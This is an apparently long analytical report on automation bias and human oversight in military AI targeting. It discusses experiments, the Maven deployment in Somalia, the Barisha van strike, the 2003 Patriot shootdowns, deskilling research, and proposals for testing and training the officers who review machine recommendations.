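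That trade can be worth making in targeting, since a wrong approval is usually worse than a wrong refusal. The procedure needs a rule for when the officer and the software disagree. If the officer writes "unclear, possibly medical" and the software then shows "repair workshop, 90 percent", a second analyst who has seen neither answer should look at the building. Otherwise the officer may change the first answer to match, or defend it out of pride. The record of both answers would also show how often officers changed their minds after seeing the software's answer, and in which direction.

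### Fluent answers from language models

An officer who asks a chat interface what a building is used for may receive a confident summary that does not distinguish between a recent photograph, an old report and the model's own inference. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when those answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when its explanations were reworded to reflect its internal confidence.

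*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on other remedies, in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies they could notice. The effect of inconsistencies is awkward for designers, because a model that writes more smoothly removes a clue that readers were using.

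Neither experiment involved targeting officers or classified intelligence. But they measured a tendency in the reader, so a more accurate model would make errors rarer without making the remaining ones easier to spot. For a question about a target, the safer format is a short set of fields: the claim, the evidence for it, the strongest evidence against it, the date of each item and a link to the original. The model can fill these in, and an empty field is easier to notice than a fact missing from a well-written paragraph.

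## Testing whether operators catch the machine's errors

A good display gives officers the chance to notice a wrong recommendation. Finding out whether they do requires a trial in which the testers know the right answer to each case and the officers do not.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of omission by failing to deal with a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, software that should flag hospitals near a target misses one that is visible in the photograph, and the officer overlooks it too. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence, for example by approving a strike on a clinic when a photograph shows ambulances at the door.

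The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Whether this looks like caution depends on the advice. For example, an officer who disbelieves a correct warning that a workshop has become a clinic may kill the patients inside.

War on the Rocks (2026) describes classic automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and giving too much weight to the one the software recommends. Tests of reviewers won't reveal alternatives that the software never showed them. To find those, someone has to search a sample of the raw photographs by hand.

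### Students with a mostly reliable aid

The best-known experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, gives the details of what appears to be the same study. Eighty students ran a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to stay aligned with a moving circle and pressing buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

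Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka gives these results for 39 of the 40 aided students, and 38 of those 39 followed at least one wrong instruction. People often misquote this figure as 39 out of 40.

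In Skitka's 1999 figures, people with the aid did better over all 100 events than people without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The statement in the paper's abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it is true only of the events the aid got wrong. The aid alone was right on 88 events, so adding a person to it made almost no difference to the score. The students using it responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events that it got wrong, and incorrectly to about five of the 88 that it got right.

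The participants were students earning course credit, and a joystick task took up much of their attention. An officer with half an hour per target might do better. But the students' job was easier in one respect, because the gauge that contradicted a wrong instruction was on the same screen and never failed.

Skitka's second experiment tested possible remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Pairs followed as many wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as individuals did. Telling people that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did printing "Verify" beside each one. People taught about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

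The result for pairs is relevant to any unit that relies on a second signature. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, and a second officer with a full queue of work is in much the same position. Another common proposal is to hold people accountable, but when Mosier, Skitka and Heers did this with airline pilots, the pilots' performance did not change significantly.

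Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Skitka's results are a little more encouraging about errors of commission. Alberdi et al. (2009) think the word "over-reliance" is part of the problem, because it suggests a single cause that training could correct. For example, an officer might search a photograph carefully but miss a hospital because the software's markers drew attention elsewhere, and training against complacency would not help much with that.

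### Soldiers, cadets and the public

Cummings warned in 2004 that automation bias could mislead people who use time-critical military decision aids. There is still little direct evidence about military users, and recent experiments have had mixed results.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory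 course on a targeting system could make them more likely to trust it too much than if they had no training.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 demographically similar members of the public. The cadets were less prone to both faults. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, although they say they cannot prove it. Some of the difference could also be due to timing, because the cadets answered in May 2025, whereas the public survey was complete by June 2023. Chatbots spread widely in between, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that experience with AI changes how people rely on it. The cadets were also volunteers who spent about 12 minutes on a survey for a little course credit, without the pressure of working a night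 shift while a colonel waits for the target list.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the experiment with the most military participants, found that they were reluctant to rely on the machine's recommendations. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and a colleague built a close replica of a military's targeting decision-support system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of this algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations to the software reduced the aversion. The colleague, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and objects that people keep claiming without evidence that automation bias occurs in targeting.

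It is fair to object that students' deference to a machine doesn't show that officers will defer to one. But officers' preference for human sources doesn't show that they can spot the machine's mistakes. If they approve 70 percent of its correct targets and 70 percent of its wrong ones, their review doesn't distinguish between the two, however averse they are to the machine. And if explanations make officers approve more of both, reducing their aversion could lead to more wrong strikes.

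According to the official inquiry into the Vincennes, Aegis recorded the aircraft's data correctly but left the crew to identify the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The inquiry supports the narrower claim that the crew disregarded good data.

### What an approval rate can hide

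Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares six invented ways of reviewing them.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught (of 100) | Good targets rejected (of 900) | Targets approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Careful | 60 | 45 | 895 | 4.5% |
| Deferential | 20 | 9 | 971 | 8.2% |
| Checks against the same faulty record | 2 | 9 | 989 | 9.9% |
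| Rejects 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 900 | 10% |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who rejects at random both approve 90 percent of the targets, and the careful reviewer approves 89.5 percent. Someone who saw only these figures could not tell the first two apart and would probably think all three were doing the same job. A high approval rate is therefore not enough to judge whether a reviewer is careful.

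The approval rate also changes when the software changes. If a better model makes only ten errors in 1,000 recommendations, the careful reviewer, working exactly as before, catches six of them and rejects about 50 good targets. The approval rate rises from about 90 to 94 percent, and only about one rejection in nine is correct, compared with more than half before. A commander who looks into the rejections will find that most were mistaken, and may well tell the reviewer to stop causing delays.

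Even a careful reviewer will agree with a wrong recommendation if they check it against the same faulty target folder that the software used. A second reviewer who read the same wrong entry would also miss the error. Two reviewers who each caught 60 percent of errors would together miss 16 in 100, but only if their checks were independent.

Reviewers can also let errors through for different reasons. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing tests like this, separates the ability to tell wrong targets from good ones and the amount of doubt it takes to make a person reject one. It measures the ability as

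d′ = z(share of wrong targets caught) − z(share of good targets rejected)

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The careful reviewer's d′ is about 1.9 and the deferential reviewer's about 1.5. On the theory's usual assumptions, somebody with the careful reviewer's ability who was as reluctant to reject good targets as the deferential one would catch about 33 wrong targets. So roughly two thirds of the gap between 60 and 20 comes from reluctance, and the rest from poorer discrimination. The distinction matters for the remedy. Better photographs and training improve discrimination, but they do little for an officer who already has doubts and does not dare to act on them.

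### Building the test

Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that a test has to cover the model, its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work together. A model's benchmark score does not measure most of these.

The trial starts with cases whose answers the testers know, such as old nominations where later evidence settled what the building was. Testers then plant errors. In some cases the contrary evidence, such as a photograph of ambulances, is on the screen. In others the officer has to ask for it. In a third group, every available record of the building is wrong or out of date, and the right response is to say that there is not enough evidence and request a new picture. The test should also include cases where the software fails to flag a protected site, so that it measures errors of omission as well as commission. Testers should report the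 results for each kind of error separately, because an officer who catches every mistyped coordinate but no outdated folders could still get a respectable average.

These tests have to run on a separate copy of the system, because a planted error in the live target list could get people killed.

If officers will have ten minutes per target in a campaign, they should have ten minutes in the trial, with the usual phone calls and messages. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants monitored several displays that were right 70, 85 or 95 percent of the time, under both high and low workload. A targeting trial could vary the software's accuracy and the workload in the same way to find the conditions under which the unit's checking fails.

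Pressure from senior officers is easy to add to a test, though asking for it is awkward. In half of the sessions, chosen at random, a senior officer calls to ask why the target list is late or says that another team has approved twice as many targets. If the same people catch fewer errors in those sessions, the problem lies with the command, and changing the software won't fix it.

The planted errors also have to be rare. If one nomination in three is wrong, officers will soon notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. But rare errors make the test long. At an error rate of 2 percent, 100 planted errors require 5,000 nominations, or 2,500 hours of review at half an hour each. Thirty officers who spend 70 percent of an eight-hour shift reviewing would take 15 working days. Each would see only three or four planted errors, which is far too few to judge any one person, though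 the total is enough to judge the unit. A shorter trial with 20 planted errors gives a much less precise estimate. If officers catch 12 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, whereas catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to between 50 and 69 percent.

Finally, the testers need to know how well the officers do without the software and how well the software does without the officers. Only that comparison revealed that Skitka's students scored almost exactly what their aid would have scored alone. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* sets a more demanding standard, comparing people's results with mathematical models of how a person and an aid could combine their judgements. McCarley notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help. In a targeting trial, testers could use such a benchmark to measure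 how much useful advice the officers failed to use.

The comparison should include the number of errors as well as the percentage. Suppose a team without software builds 200 targets and 4 percent are wrong, which leads to eight wrong strikes. The careful reviewer in the table approves many more targets, of which 4.5 percent are wrong, and that leads to 40 wrong strikes. A military could truthfully report that its accuracy had barely changed, even though it had made five times as many wrong strikes.

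### Maven in Somalia

Casualty records from real campaigns should show whether such software makes strikes safer. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) tried to answer this for Somalia, where Project Maven's object-detection software arrived in December 2017. The Intercept published the investigation with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

The investigation compared the two years before that date with the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes in the first period and 153 in the second. Its minimum count of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Reports of dead or injured civilians followed about one strike in seven before Maven and more than one in five afterwards.

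The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The change from one in seven to one in five may also be due to chance. With so few strikes, a gap of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in four, assuming the strikes are independent.

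The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software.

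There is also some doubt about whether anybody was using the software. Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. The two years "after Maven" therefore include a period when the software was disconnected, and no public record shows which strikes it contributed to after it was reconnected.

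The casualty figures also have problems. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the data collection changed hands partway through the second period. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The new comparison has at least 104 in four years, so it probably includes weaker reports or newer records. The official count can't replace these estimates. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged two deaths since 2007, while Airwars estimated at least 71.

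Shabibi concedes that other factors contributed, and that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures support the article's main conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. They do not show that Maven caused the extra deaths, though a reader could easily infer that from the headline. A log of which strikes used Maven would allow a far better comparison, between similar strikes under the same rules.

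### The van at Barisha

The second case in Shabibi's investigation is a single strike during the American special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, on 26 October 2019. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack on it.

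The strike killed two of the three men in the van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand and says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The Pentagon maintained that they were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the military's own report on the strike, which NPR obtained by suing. The van turned onto the road towards the compound and drove 165 metres before an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. After the aircraft hit the van, a pilot took a second explosion as a sign of weapons on board, but investigators could not later establish what it was. Apart from the troops' split-second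 judgement, NPR found no evidence in the file that the men were combatants. The Pentagon opened a new investigation after further reporting (NPR, 2024), but according to Shabibi it never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat is telling the truth, the mistake came afterwards, when people decided that the van was hostile. This doesn't fit the usual definition of an error of commission, because nothing in the public account suggests that the software labelled the van a threat or recommended attacking it. Yet the detection gave the commander something to attack and very little time to think about it. A test that scored only the detection would count this case as a success. To catch the error, testers have to follow each case through to the decision to fire and check whether the people inside were lawful targets.

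Barisha is only one strike, and the claim about Maven's part in it surfaced only in 2026. One strike can't show how often detections lead to mistaken strikes, or how often the software has alerted crews to civilians they would otherwise have hit.

### Claims of greater precision

Supporters of these systems counter that better detection saves civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another said an algorithm would never have taken the shot in a 2011 friendly-fire incident.

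Both claims are plausible, because software that detects a child walking into the frame can stop a strike, and people watching several screens do miss things. But they are about what would have happened in a single case, and they come from people who worked on the project. They also assume that the crew failed to see something visible. Detecting more people around a car helps a crew that had missed them, but not one that has seen them and believes they are militants.

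The Pentagon has published one measurement in its annual report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office that works on reducing civilian harm. According to the report, which Shoker and Dorsey cite, the centre developed a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant, which cut the time needed to validate such data by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy, and they point out that the centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025. Any benefit to civilians depends on how officers use the time saved. The exercise would have been better evidence of accuracy if somebody had put out-of-date entries for a few clinics into the data and counted how many the officers found.

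## Keeping operators able to do the work without the machine

An officer has to know what a sound target folder looks like to catch an error in one. Analysts learn that largely by building folders themselves. When software builds the folders, the people who check them get less of that practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in chemical plants and power stations. She begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to replace them. The designer automates every task that engineers can specify, which leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

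Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. A practised operator can move an industrial plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, but one who has only watched for months overshoots and has to correct. The unpractised operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

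Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought that people would forget classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that automated plants then depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

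An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over does not have that picture.

Watching the machine is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has a poor basis for rejecting its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

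Her paper is mainly an argument, with few measurements. In targeting, taking over means setting the recommendation aside and rebuilding the case from the photographs and reports. The analyst usually has time to do that for a fixed building.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, an arrangement called management by exception. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely.

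John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent and led it to rely on automatic mode.

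In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it descended, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The crew sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

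The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found no negligence by the crew. The inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder, which should have replied to the identification check. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. One was the transponder's failure, probably caused by a power failure that the cockpit did not show. Another was that the computer's criteria were far too broad for the threat from Iraq, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check that all coalition aircraft used.

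The British summary says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from much of the command network, not that the machine fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

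Accounts differ on how long the operators could have waited before firing on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds, which is close to the ten-second veto that Cummings describes. The longer figure may be counted from the first appearance of the track and the shorter ones from the computer's recommendation, but none of the three sources explains the difference, so the ten-second figure remains uncertain.

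On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, and seconds later a second battery did the same. Each report made the other operators more confident. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

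Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference with the radar had created a false track. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the command centre's order to bring the launchers to "ready" caused them to fire. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead. According to the Post, the official summary says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This omits the possibility that the officer who gave the order did not mean to fire.

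The inquiry also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Software, skill and vigilance

The classification software failed both times, but such failures were rare. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, so the two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights. American Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, however. Nine were against real ballistic missiles and the other two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore believe, correctly, that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile,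 and still be wrong nearly one time in five when it fired. That percentage is very uncertain with so few engagements, but the same problem can arise wherever friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. Here the ratio was more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate made friendly aircraft a large share of the targets.

The Army had reason to expect this. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but operators' training did not include the results.

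Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). This is the most direct evidence of deskilling in a weapons unit, but it is a judgement from a slide presentation, with no before-and-after test scores.

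An officer whose skills are described as "atrophied" may have forgotten how to follow aircraft, or may have joined too late to learn. Hawley's account suggests the second was common, since after 1991 the Army shortened training and put less experienced people in key positions. Refresher courses help people who have forgotten, but people who never learned need longer initial training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained "to such a limited standard".

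Poor vigilance is the explanation with the least support in the public accounts, though boredom may have contributed. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, saw the problem this way and asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But the crew that fired on the Tornado noticed the track, checked it and made a decision, and the crews in the second case were reporting to one another. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace and an understanding of how the system could be wrong, so a more alert crew with the same training might have fired just as quickly.

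At Vane's request, Hawley's team investigated in 2004 and recommended redesigning the system so that people made the firing decisions, and developing more expert crews. Two years later, in a test of new software meant to fix many of the faults, crews made errors like those of 2003. Their training had gone badly, and planners rewrote test events to avoid what the crews could not do. By 2017 the Army had added oversight to firing decisions and was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley still found training too short, and crews still struggled when a test departed from its script.

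Crews can also lack practice for reasons other than automation. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets for cruise missiles and shot one down. The Navy's inquiry called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. It also found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of its carrier group, and that this was one factor in the incident (The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). The equipment was also at fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports $55 million in spending to correct deficiencies in the ship's Aegis combat system.

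### Measurements from aviation and medicine

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

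The experiment had no scores from before the pilots began to use automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much the pilots had lost. It does suggest that manual skills last better than Bainbridge feared, and that she was right to worry about knowledge. The loss of knowledge matters more for targeting officers, because almost all of their job is thinking.

The best before-and-after figures come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using software to spot growths in live video of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before it arrived and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before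 (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of that size within three months is large, but the study was observational, and something else may have changed when the software arrived. Critics pointed out that the centres were also doing many more colonoscopies by then, so the doctors may have been more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software to point things out, in which case their performance might recover quickly.

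The colonoscopy result applies best to analysts who search drone video or satellite photographs for vehicles, because the task is similar and their software also marks suspicious spots on the screen. An analyst who loses the software for a day may miss more vehicles than colleagues who never had it. The result is less relevant to deciding whether a building is a workshop or a clinic, which depends on several sources and on knowledge of the place. Both studies tested how well people worked without help, not whether they caught wrong advice, which is a related but separate ability.

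There appears to be no public before-and-after test of targeting analysts, although one would take little of their time. A unit could give its analysts old cases with known answers, have them work without the software, record how many they get right, and repeat the test every year with different cases. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 60 to 50 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 385 cases per round. Forty analysts could cover that with ten cases each, which would take each analyst five hours at half an hour a case. The first round has to come before most of the unit has grown used to the software, because the starting point can't be measured afterwards.

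### Moral judgement as a skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extends the worry to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that people learn to judge well by practice. They meet real situations, notice which facts matter, act, see what follows and improve. Good intentions are not enough without this skill. If machines handle the situations in which people would have practised, fewer people will develop the skill, and those who have it may lose it.

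By working through many cases and arguing about them with a lawyer, an officer learns how strikes differ and how to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for what a strike would achieve. An officer who has only seen a box marked "within limits" hasn't practised that judgement. That officer may do well until a case comes up that the limits don't account for, such as a workshop whose mechanics also repair the town's ambulances.

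Vallor's argument is philosophical, and experiments have not established that moral judgement decays in this way. Practice can also make judgement worse. An officer who approves hundreds of strikes and never hears who died may become quicker and more callous. On Vallor's account, practice teaches only if people learn what followed from their decisions, so officers who are handed back the weighing would also need that feedback. Vallor also accepts that technology can improve moral skill, for example if it leaves people more time for hard cases or shows them consequences they would have missed.

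### Which skills can safely lapse

People let skills go when machines make them unnecessary, and some targeting skills are not worth keeping. Before Maven, staff moved detections between systems by hand, and nobody needs to stay good at that. Operators develop new skills in their place, such as knowing which sites the software tends to mislabel or what its confidence score leaves out.

This reply is right about much of the clerical work, but the new skills often depend on the old ones. An analyst who has learned that the software confuses clinics with workshops still has to recognise a clinic from above to catch the next error. In Hawley's experience, automation often raised the expertise operators needed, because they had to understand both the air battle and how the computer was interpreting it.

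Operators need different skills when the software stops than when it is wrong. Bainbridge observed that where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the answer to a failure is to shut it down. This is often true of deliberate targeting. If the software fails, a commander can usually postpone strikes on fixed buildings, so the ability to build 40 target folders a day by hand can lapse at little risk to civilians. A crew facing incoming missiles cannot wait, so it has to keep its manual skills. But postponing strikes does not help when the software makes a wrong recommendation and everyone believes it, so every reviewer needs to stay able to recognise one.

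### What the remedies cost

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A targeting analyst could practice this way by building one folder from the raw intelligence every two weeks. At six hours a folder, that takes 7.5 percent of an 80-hour fortnight, or the time of three analysts in a unit of 40. Nobody seems to have tested this in targeting. If analysts finish before seeing the software's version, they can also compare the two, which gives them feedback and may reveal something the software missed.

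Exercises with the system switched off are less of a burden, since a unit can run them just a few times a year. They prepare operators for an outage or a jammed network but do not teach them to question the software when it is working normally.

There is better evidence for exercises in which the system is wrong. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met rare failures of the aid during training checked its later advice significantly more thoroughly, though the training did not remove the risk completely. Skitka similarly found that teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios that included events they had not been briefed on.

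Most of the effort goes into writing good training cases and changing them often, because crews soon learn a fixed set. Bainbridge pointed out that trainers cannot simulate faults nobody has imagined, so they should teach general strategies for working out what is wrong. She also warned against making the real computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it.

Rotating people between jobs takes few resources, but whether it helps depends on which jobs they move between. An analyst who spends some months building target folders and some months reviewing them keeps both skills. By contrast, according to Hawley, the Army's usual rotation moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

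Keeping experienced analysts is slower and more expensive, because it means changing pay, promotion and the length of postings. After the 2003 shootdowns, one Army report suggested putting more senior officers in charge of Patriot batteries, according to the Arms Control Association. Experience alone does not protect people, since the Polish doctors had plenty of it. But analysts who built folders by hand before the software arrived are like Bainbridge's former manual operators. They can write realistic exercises and explain to newcomers why a folder looks wrong, and a unit that loses them cannot quickly train replacements.

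Some officers are now asking for this kind of expertise. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, writing for the Washington Institute in November 2026, concluded from the Iran campaign that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. The aim is right, but questioning the machine can become another rote drill. Analysts who query every tenth target just to show they are doing it will not catch more errors. A training programme should therefore set its standard by how many wrong recommendations analysts catch and how many good ones they wrongly reject, and treat hours of instruction as a means of meeting it.

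ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) doubts that training can do much, arguing that brittle and opaque software is a design problem rather than an operator problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Patriot's history partly supports this. Practice could not have narrowed the criteria that a descending Tornado matched, and Hawley found that evaluators had for years dismissed problems with Patriot as training issues to fix later, most of which were never fixed. But better training could have taught the officer in the command centre what "ready" would do.

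The Army also handled equipment faults and crew failures differently. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an evaluator tracked the work. If the test showed that crews could not do the job, the evaluator could tell the training commands but judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them.

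## How automation changes an operator's sense of responsibility

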